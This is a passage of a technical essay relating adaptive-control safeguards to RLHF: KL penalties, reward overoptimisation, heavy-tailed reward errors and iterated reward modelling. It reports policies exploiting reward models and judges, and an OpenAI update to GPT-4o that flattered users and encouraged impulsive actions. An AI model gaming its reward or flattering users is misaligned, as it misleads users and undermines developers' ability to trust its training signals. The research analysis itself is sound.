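Narendra and Annaswamy's *e-modification* of 1987 reduces the bias by making the leak proportional to the size of the error, replacing $\sigma\hat\theta$ with $\sigma|e|\hat\theta$. The leak vanishes when the estimate fits the data. In the table, the true parameter is 1, the disturbance is 0.01, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and each estimate starts at zero.

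| Regressor $\phi$ | No correction | σ-modification | e-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The last row has the numbers from Tsakalis's example of bursting, in which the input then rises to 1. Without a correction, the prediction is wrong by about 10. With either leak, it is wrong by about 1, but the estimator has lost almost all its information about the parameter.

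Forgetting can prevent the state from settling at zero if the plant needs feedback to be stable. With σ-modification at $\sigma = 0.1$ and the unstable plant $dx/dt = x + u$, the leak weakens the feedback whenever $x$ is small. As a result, $|x|$ settles at about 0.32, even with no disturbance.

*Normalisation* divides the update by the size of the regressor:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\gamma\,\phi\,e}{1+\mu\,\phi^{\top}\phi}.$$

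Here $\mu$ is a positive constant. For a similar rule in discrete time, Annaswamy and Fradkov report that without noise the parameter error never exceeds its initial value, however large the regressor is. This prevents the overly large corrections that made the truck run away. But learning is slower when signals are large. Drift also continues, because dividing $x^2$ by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

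Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, compared three safeguards on a simulated aircraft: a dead zone, σ-modification and e-modification. When the weights of the controller's neural network were not drifting, all three made tracking worse than it was without them. With a network of 70 neurons, whose weights did drift, all three improved tracking. E-modification did best of the three in both cases, though they note that it may perform poorly under large oscillating disturbances. They also describe a NASA and Boeing programme that flew neural-network controllers on an F-15B from 2006 to 2008. Some flights with simulated faults led to pilot-induced roll oscillations, and the engineers later added dead zones and a factor that shrinks the weights.

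### Enough excitation to outweigh the disturbance

An engineer can also leave the adaptive law alone and make the command more informative. Narendra and Annaswamy proved in 1986 that all signals stay bounded if

$$\epsilon_0 > k_0\,v_{\max},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the level of excitation in the reference model's state and $k_0$ is a constant that depends on the reference model. In the case with one state, $k_0 = 1/d$, so the excitation must exceed $v_{\max}/d$. This is also the smallest safe threshold for a dead zone. The engineer can therefore either ignore errors of the size that a disturbance can cause or move the plant by more than that. They also proved a partial converse. For some adaptive systems and disturbances, there are reference signals that send the gain to minus infinity.

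Unlike a leak, excitation adds no bias to the parameter estimates. But it requires the plant to keep moving, which defeats the purpose of a regulator meant to hold the plant still.

### Counterparts in machine learning

Gaudio and colleagues pair four of these safeguards with methods from machine learning.

| Adaptive control | Machine learning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| σ-modification | Weight decay | None under plain gradient descent |
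| Projection | Projected gradient descent | The control version often slows the parameter before it reaches the boundary |
| Dead zone | Early stopping | Early stopping uses separate validation data and ends training for good |
| Normalisation | AdaGrad and Adam | These divide by past gradients, not by the regressor |

Weight decay is the clearest match. It adds $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, and the gradient of this term is $\sigma\theta$, the leak in σ-modification. Weight decay did not come from control, though. Statisticians have used the same penalty since Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970, mainly to stop models from fitting noise. The match does not hold under Adam, which divides the leak by $\sqrt v$ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large recent gradients leak more slowly. Many developers therefore apply weight decay as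 a separate step.

Dead zones and early stopping both halt learning when further updates would mostly fit noise. A dead zone lets adaptation resume as soon as the error grows, which a controller needs because the system it controls can change.

*Gradient clipping*, which Gaudio and colleagues do not discuss, scales a gradient down if its length exceeds a limit $c$, using the formula $g \leftarrow g\,\min(1,\,c/\|g\|)$. At most, it shares a mechanism with normalisation, since both prevent one extreme measurement from causing a huge step. Clipping is stricter in one respect, because a normalised update can still be large if the error is large. But clipping does not protect against drift, which consists of small steps that never reach the limit. It can also reverse the direction of the average update. If the gradient is −1 nine times out of ten and +11 the tenth time, its average is +0.2, but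 clipping at 1 changes the average to −0.8.

All of these methods are used in neural network training generally. The KL penalty in RLHF is more closely tied to alignment, because its main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in a model of human preferences.

### The KL penalty as a leak

The KL penalty is also missing from Gaudio and colleagues' comparison, but a short calculation relates it to σ-modification. If the policy's weights $\theta$ are close to the reference model's weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then

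$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \approx \tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\top}F\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much each change in the weights alters the policy's answers. The gradient of the penalty is then $\beta F(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where weight decay has $\sigma\theta$. The policy leaks towards the reference model instead of towards zero, which is sensible because a language model with all its weights at zero is useless.

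Because of the matrix $F$, the KL penalty has no effect on weight changes that leave the answers to the training prompts unchanged, so the weights can still drift in those directions. The penalty therefore protects the model's behaviour on the training prompts, not its parameters. σ-modification, by contrast, acts in every direction and has the most effect where the data are weakest. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often estimate the KL penalty token by token from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

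Like σ-modification, the penalty introduces a bias. Suppose that the reference model gives a good answer 1 per cent of the time, and that this answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the good answer a probability of 99.6 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$ but only 7 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with an answer checker that accepted some wrong answers. In one setting where training without the penalty favoured correct answers, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty had pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of correct and wrong answers among those the checker accepted.

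### A guarantee for bounded reward errors

If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one for every possible answer, the KL penalty limits the damage. *PoEM* (2026) compares the policy that is optimal for the learned reward with the one that would be optimal for the true reward under the same penalty. The KL divergence between them is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

The proof has two steps. Changing the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes any policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy trained on the learned reward falls short of the true optimum by at most $2\varepsilon$. For a KL-regularised objective, this shortfall equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained and optimal policies, so the divergence is at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$. With $\varepsilon = \beta = 0.1$, this bound is 2, while the sharper bound $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$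 is 0.5.

This is the same kind of guarantee that σ-modification provides, in that a bounded error has a bounded effect. It is much harder to rely on in RLHF, because the bound must hold for answers that nobody has judged. Policy training selects answers with high scores, and some of these scores are high only because the reward model is wrong, whereas a disturbance such as the slope of a road doesn't depend on the controller's estimates.

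### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when reward errors have no such bound. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Suppose the reference model has probability $t^{-3}$ of writing a worthless answer that scores about $t$, and the trained policy has probability $t^{-0.8}$ of doing so.

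| Score $t$ | Frequency under the reference | Frequency under the policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in $10^4$ | 10 | 0.0024 |
| $10^{10}$ | 1 in $10^{30}$ | 1 in $10^8$ | 100 | 0.0000005 |

The second policy gains ten times as much score at a far smaller KL divergence, and almost all its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while being no more useful than the reference model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove only that such policies exist, and they think ordinary training is more likely to produce a different kind of policy.

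If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in score. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. If a language model gave the best example they found as 1 per cent of its answers, its average score would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

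Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that reward overoptimisation occurs anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In their example, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero, but if it is large enough, almost all of the very highest scores go to middling answers.

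### Experiments with the penalty

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed. They took scores from a small reward model, raised them to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a test of which answer the reward model prefers would not detect it. A stronger reward model, not used in training, judged the results. Under the KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

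Replacing KL with a *Rényi divergence* prevented the collapse. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's answers, so even a rare answer counts heavily if its ratio is huge. For the two policies in the table above, it is about 16 and 32. Zhang and colleagues also prove that limiting this divergence bounds the gain in score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They do not claim that ordinary reward models are heavy-tailed, so the experiment shows a possible failure, not necessarily a common one.

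The penalty can fail without any such manipulation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this happens because the penalty narrows the set of policies but training still maximises a wrong reward. It proposes correcting the reward instead, and notes that some recent large training runs on reasoning have dropped the KL penalty.

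### Failure with a correct reward

The penalty can also fail when the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, which follows the gradient of the average reward. In a problem constructed for the paper, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Even as the average reward rises during training, the probability of that answer becomes exponentially small before it recovers.

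This can happen because REINFORCE reinforces each answer in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the best answer has probability 1/6 and reward 1, a decent one has probability 1/2 and reward 0.9, and the rest of the probability is spread over many worthless answers. The average reward is 0.62. The decent answer exceeds this average by less than the best answer does, but it occurs three times as often, so its logit, the number from which the model computes its probability, rises more than twice as fast. As a result, the best answer's probability falls at first.

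A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this collapse would also keep the policy from getting close to the optimum. If the penalty is weak enough to allow near-optimal performance, it pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost disappeared. Huang, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend using a strong penalty and periodically resetting the reference model to the latest policy. They prove that this avoids the collapse for a simplified class of models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets also worked better in RLHF than gradually weakening a penalty for moving away from the original model.

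Resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each round removes part of the protection that a leak provides. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{i r/\beta}$, which is the same result as dividing the original penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $i$. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. σ-modification would also lose its guarantee if the estimate leaked towards its own recent value instead of towards a fixed point.

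## Can a model learned under one controller be trusted under the next?

Engineers can trust a model under a new controller only if that controller keeps the plant close to behaviour the old data covered. A model that fits well under gentle control may be badly wrong under aggressive control. RLHF has the same problem when training moves the policy's answers away from the ones people judged.

### Two plants that look alike

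Anderson's 2005 paper on the failures of adaptive control gives an example with two plants:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)} .$$

$P_2$ has an extra lag, ten times as fast as the main one. If an engineer applies a constant input of 1, both outputs rise to 1 and never differ by more than 0.08. Anyone who recorded $P_2$'s output with a little measurement noise would probably accept $P_1$ as its model.

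Now add a controller that sets the input to $k(r-y)$, where $r$ is the command and $k$ is the gain. With a gain of 1 and a command of 1, both outputs settle at 0.5 and stay within 0.07 of each other on the way. With a gain of 100, the model $P_1$ predicts a quick, smooth rise to 0.99. The real plant's poles are the solutions of

$$s^2 + 11s + 10(1+k) = 0,$$

which for $k = 100$ are about $-5.5 \pm 31.3i$. Its output overshoots by 58 per cent and keeps swinging for about 0.7 time units, while the model predicts that everything is over in 0.05.

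| Gain | Final output | Overshoot predicted by $P_1$ | Overshoot of $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | none |
| 4 | 0.80 | none | 2% |
| 8 | 0.89 | none | 11% |
| 16 | 0.94 | none | 23% |
| 100 | 0.99 | none | 58% |

The extra lag barely affects slow signals, and a gain of 1 produces mostly slow signals. A high gain makes the loop fast enough for the lag to matter. A third lag, ten times faster still, would be even harder to see in the open-loop record, but it would make the loop unstable at any gain above about 122.

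Two plants can also behave very differently in open loop but almost identically in closed loop. For example, $100/(s+1)$ is stable and $100/(s-1)$ is unstable, but with a feedback gain of 1 their closed-loop poles are −101 and −99. How good a model is therefore depends on the controller it will be used with.

### Changing the controller in small steps

In the 1990s control engineers turned identification and design into a repeated cycle. They ran the plant under the present controller, fitted a model to the data, and designed a new controller from the model. For some common design goals, the most useful data would come from a loop that already runs the ideal controller. Engineers don't have that controller in advance, but each cycle can bring the experiment closer to it. Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995) tied the objectives of both identification and control design to the real loop's final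 performance, and weighted the control design by frequency.

The cycle can still fail if a single redesign changes too much. An engineer who goes straight from a gain of 1 to 100 relies on the model where no data support it. An engineer who doubles the gain each time sees an 11 per cent overshoot at a gain of 8, where the model predicted none. This overshoot does little harm. The new record also contains faster signals, so a refitted model can include the second lag. The engineer can then use that model to predict the 58 per cent overshoot at a gain of 100 without trying it.

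Anderson and Kosut proposed a method of this kind in 1991 and named it after windsurfing. Kosut (2001) explains that a beginner starts with gentle corrections and tightens them while learning. Beginners also overreact when conditions change, and fall, but the moments before a fall may help them learn the next step. *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, by Lee, Anderson and colleagues, turned this into a procedure that starts with a rough model of a stable plant and a cautious controller. Each cycle of identification and redesign raises the *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies over which the loop can follow a command. Anderson (2002) stresses that each increase should be modest, because a controller designed from a slightly wrong model may make the real loop unstable.

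Small steps don't help if the goal is unattainable. Suppose the designer wants a steady error of 1 per cent and an overshoot below 10 per cent. On the model $P_1$, a gain of 99 achieves both. On $P_2$, the overshoot stays below 10 per cent only up to a gain of about 7.7, where the steady error is still more than 11 per cent. A more elaborate controller could do better, but an algorithm restricted to this type of controller would only make the loop worse if it kept adjusting the gain to reach the goal. In a 2005 paper, Anderson therefore called for adaptive algorithms that can report when their goal is unattainable.

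### How reward overoptimisation works

In RLHF, optimising a policy too hard against an old reward model is the counterpart of setting a gain too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, instead of people to mark the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs, optimised a policy against each one, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

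The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score to the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the policy and its starting point, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

In best-of-$n$, the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They chose the first formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to 60,000. Under the second formula, a reinforcement learning run loses everything it gained once it has gone about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, while a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. They found no simple formula for how the number of comparisons affects the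 results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up that question.

Light-tailed random errors that are independent of quality can't explain the decline, as the work by Kwa and colleagues also implies. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline occurs because the policy's answers leave the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers might always be better within that range but stop being better beyond it.

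A small calculation shows how this works. Let $x$ be the length of an answer, measured from the reference model's average, and let its true quality be $x - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 1$. The reference model's lengths have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the reward model is a straight line, so it can't represent the bend. If developers fit it by least squares to differences in quality between pairs of answers from a policy with average length $m$, its slope is

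$$s = 1 - m .$$

The slope is 1 on the reference model's answers, so the reward model's score rises with every increase in length. Training the policy with a KL coefficient $\beta$ then moves the average length to $s/\beta$ and leaves the variance unchanged.

As the average length $m$ rises from 0, the learned score rises by $m$, but true quality rises only by $m - m^2/2$. True quality peaks at $m = 1$, returns to its starting value at $m = 2$, and keeps falling after that. With $\beta = 0.5$, training ends at $m = 2$, so the score has risen steadily but the answers are no better than before. The KL divergence is $m^2/2$, so if $d$ is its square root, the true gain is $d(\sqrt2 - d)$. This has the same form as the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-$n$, although their reward models were large networks and this one is linear.

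### When more of the old data does not help

In this example, another ten million comparisons of the reference model's answers would still give a slope of 1. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general point in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With unlimited data from the original policy, training finds the reward model that best fits human preferences on that policy's answers, but a later policy needs the one that fits best on its own. If no reward model of the chosen type matches human preferences everywhere, the two generally differ, and more data from the original policy brings training closer to a model that is wrong for the later one.

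The argument applies only when the policy changes and the reward model is too simple. If the reward model in the length example were a parabola, unlimited comparisons of the old answers would determine the whole curve, and the model would stay accurate however far the policy moved. Anderson's plants meet the same two conditions. A first-order model can't represent the second lag, and the new controller produces signals fast enough for that lag to matter. More excitation at low frequencies would only make an engineer more certain of the wrong model.

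Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model without asking people for new judgements. When they retrain it for a later policy $\pi_i$, they weight the old comparisons much as developers weight old answers in reinforcement learning. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by an *importance weight*,

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1|x)\,\pi_i(y_2|x)}{\pi_1(y_1|x)\,\pi_1(y_2|x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the two answers. In the length example, enough old data with these weights would give a slope of −1 at $m = 2$, which correctly favours shorter answers there.

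Here too, a few large weights can dominate the rest. If each answer in a pair has 50 tokens and the new policy makes every token 10 per cent more likely, the pair's weight is about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so in their language model experiments they raised the weights to the power 0.001 and softened them in a second way. They retrained the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples, and from then on measured the KL penalty from the latest policy.

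The new method did better than ordinary training. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 73.6 per cent after three stages of the new method. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the figure rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, for instance from 66.1 to 69.5 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

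It's less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. The weights were raised to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of 14,000 into 1.01, so the retraining used almost the same data with almost equal weights. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training scored 59.6 per cent. Moving only the KL reference raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from letting the policy move further. The clearest support for the argument comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the weights without raising them to a power. Ordinary training stalled, while the corrected version came close to the optimum in three stages.

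Weighting also can't supply information that the old data lack. If a record of $P_2$ contains almost no fast signals, giving more weight to the few it has mostly amplifies their noise. At some point the engineer has to run a new experiment, and the developer has to ask people about new answers.

### Four rounds of RLHF

Gao and colleagues predicted how much fresh judgements should help. Suppose that developers divide a training run of distance $d$ into $k$ shorter runs and train a new reward model before each. Every run then contributes $(d/k)\left(a - b\log(d/k)\right)$, so the final gold score exceeds that of a single run by

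$$b\,d\,\log k .$$

The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$, so each round adds less than the one before. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model again stood in for the human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model marked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

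The experiments varied three choices. A new reward model could learn from the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a fixed-size sample of them. Policy training could use the newest reward model or combine it with earlier ones. Each round could start from the original policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the two.

Every way of combining the data did much better in the fourth round than in the first. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Average scores didn't capture all of this overoptimisation. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores under the two reward models, they found that in every round the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved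 far enough.

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, perhaps partly because the pooled set was four times as large as the newest one by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues point to the known benefit of more data. The version that used only the newest comparisons is more informative because it had the same number of comparisons in every round and always started from the original policy, so the main difference between its rounds was which policy had written the compared answers. It still improved substantially, which is good evidence that judgements of the current policy's answers are more useful than the same number of judgements of the original policy's.

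Combining several reward models helped little with the small models. With 160 million parameters, it worked almost as well as pooling the data, but averaging the models' scores requires developers to run several models at once.

Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become less varied, which left later training little to select from. The blended start improved steadily on average, but its worst runs did not recover.

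Control redesign usually avoids this problem because an engineer computes each new controller from the model rather than from the old controller. A policy is both the current controller and the starting point for the next one, so any damage to it carries over. Restarting from the original policy removes the damage but also discards whatever the policy had learned since.

Gao and colleagues' prediction assumed that each round continues from the last policy and that runs are short. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, the result was poor, but their first round had gone well past the peak, so the result may not contradict the prediction. This is like raising a controller's gain from 1 to 100 in one step and identifying the plant again only afterwards. Wolf and colleagues advise stopping each round early if the next one will build on its policy, which is close to the windsurfing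 rule, but they did not test how well shorter rounds work.

### When does repeated retraining settle?

Fresh data in every round do not guarantee that the rounds converge. In the length example, the slope after each round depends on the policy that the previous slope produced:

$$s_{k+1} = 1 - \frac{s_k}{\beta}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $-1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, the rounds converge. If $\beta$ is less than 1, the reward model first overrates longer answers, then shorter ones, and the swings grow like those of the runaway truck. The table shows the policy's average length after each round.

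| Round | $\beta = 2$, newest data | $\beta = 0.5$, newest data | $\beta = 0.5$, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −10 | 0.67 |

The best average length under the penalty is 0.33 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 0.5$. Pooling the comparisons reaches the best length here because it makes the reward model change less from one round to the next.

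*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition for this kind of convergence. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, its rates change, which changes the data again.

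Their condition depends on how strongly each part of this loop responds. Suppose that changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far one must move the data points on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. Suppose also that shifting a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most $L$, and that the loss curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Two models that differ by $\delta$ then produce data that differ by at most $\varepsilon\delta$. This changes the gradient by at most $L\varepsilon\delta$ and so moves the retrained parameters by at most $L\varepsilon\delta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together if

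$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L},$$

and the rounds converge to a single *stable* model, which retraining leaves unchanged. Control engineers would recognise a small-gain condition, under which a loop is stable if the amplifications around it multiply to less than 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each assumption matters. If the loss is $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and $y$ is a small positive multiple of the last deployed $\theta$, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the deployed $\theta$. This happens because the loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum always lies at one end of the range. RLHF with a linear reward and no KL penalty would jump to extremes for the same reason.

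Large networks rarely have losses that curve upwards everywhere, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees nothing if any assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that don't curve this way, but it has to change the assumption about how the data respond. No one could simply look up $\varepsilon$ for a language model and its human judges.

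Even if retraining converges, the stable model need not be the best one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin comes in two kinds, $X = 1$ and $X = -1$, and lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)X$ when the published forecast is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining converges to $\theta = 0.25$, which has an average squared error of 0.1875. But $\theta = 0.33$ has an error of 0.1833, because the more extreme forecast makes the coins more biased and so easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls lowering the error by changing the outcomes *steering*, as opposed to learning, and compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

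Control engineers had found a related gap 25 years earlier. *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes* (Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers, 1995) showed that alternating between identification and design need not lead to even a locally best controller if the model is too simple. In both cases, each step treats the current data as fixed, although the next choice will change them. The length example has no such gap, because people's preferences there stay the same whatever the policy writes. If reading long answers made people prefer them, a policy could also raise its score by changing people's preferences.

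### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

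The case fits the comparison only in part. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that user ratings were a good guide to the old model's answers but a bad guide to the new one's. Users may have favoured agreeable answers all along, and the update may simply have given their ratings more influence. The fault would then be a badly chosen objective rather than a model used outside its range. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This hints at a performative effect, but the statement includes no measurements of one.

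OpenAI did take a small step first by trying the update on a few users, as a cautious engineer would. But it judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A test at a gain of 8 protects the engineer because the overshoot shows up in the measured output. OpenAI's trial had no measurement that would show sycophancy, apart from the testers' impressions. The company has since said it will treat such impressions as grounds for blocking a release.

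### How close is the correspondence?

Reward overoptimisation through a change of policy meets all three tests for a rediscovery. In both fields, the failure is that optimising against a model makes the real system worse while the model predicts improvement. It occurs under the same condition, when the model is too simple and a new controller takes the system into regions that the old data barely cover. The remedies also match, since control engineers and AI developers both collect new data under the new controller, and both do better if they limit how far each redesign goes.

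The two fields share a mechanism but not a theorem. The small-gain argument carries over to the length example, but nobody has shown that its assumptions hold for a large reward model. Alignment researchers also found the idea outside control theory. Ackermann and colleagues build on statistical work from 2000 about models fitted to one population and used on another, and Wolf and colleagues cite performative prediction. The control work is older than both of these sources.

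RLHF also lacks a reliable measure of how large a step is safe. For a linear plant, an engineer can use the model and its likely error to calculate how far the gain can rise before the loop risks instability. RLHF developers mostly use KL divergence to judge this, but Gao and colleagues warn that it is a poor guide across methods, since reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The standard procedure also has no way to show that its goal is unattainable, because policy training returns a high-scoring policy even when no policy could meet the goal.

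## Can a system that learns from its own decisions settle on the wrong answer?

A system that learns from its own decisions can settle on a wrong answer if that answer leads to decisions whose results agree with it. Adaptive controllers can get stuck this way permanently. Language models trained on judgements of their own answers have a milder version of the problem, in which a good answer goes undiscovered for a very long time because the model hardly ever writes it.

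### What feedback hides

Suppose a plant follows $y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + b\,u_k$, where $a$ and $b$ are unknown, and a controller applies the feedback $u_k = -K y_k$ with a fixed gain $K$. Then

$$y_{k+1} = (a - bK)\,y_k .$$

An engineer can estimate only $a - bK$ from this loop's data, however long the recording. If $a = b = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, the output halves at every step. A model with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$ predicts the same, since $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Random disturbances don't help, because they keep $y$ changing but $u$ changes in proportion. The regressor $(y, u)$ therefore always lies on the same line and is not persistently exciting.

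Closed-loop identification has two classical remedies. The engineer can add an external test signal $d$ to the input, so that the output follows $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + b\,d_k$ and its response to $d$ shows whether $b$ is 1 or 0.8. The engineer can also switch between controllers. With $K = 0.25$, the true plant multiplies the output by 0.75 at each step, while the rival model would multiply it by 0.7. The two gains give two equations, whose only solution is $a = b = 1$.

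Both remedies disturb a control loop that may be working well. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, note that these deliberate disturbances must be small or rare enough not to worsen long-run performance.

### Estimates that confirm themselves

An adaptive controller changes its gain whenever its estimate changes, so it sometimes provides the second gain by itself. For example, suppose the cost is the average of $y^2 + u^2$ and random noise of variance 1 disturbs the plant at every step. The best gain is then 0.618 for the true plant and 0.578 for the rival, so a certainty-equivalent controller that adopts the rival moves from 0.5 to 0.578. At that gain the rival predicts a factor of 0.438, but the plant's factor is 0.422, so new data expose the error.

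The model $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.6$ also fits the data at $K = 0.5$, and the best gain for this model is 0.5. A controller that adopts the model therefore keeps its gain at 0.5, so the model continues to fit new data. Almost every gain between 0 and 1 has a false model of this kind.

| Estimated $a$ | Estimated $b$ | Gain applied | Factor, predicted and actual | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 (correct) | 0.618 | 0.382 | none |
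| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.760 | 0.200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 32% |
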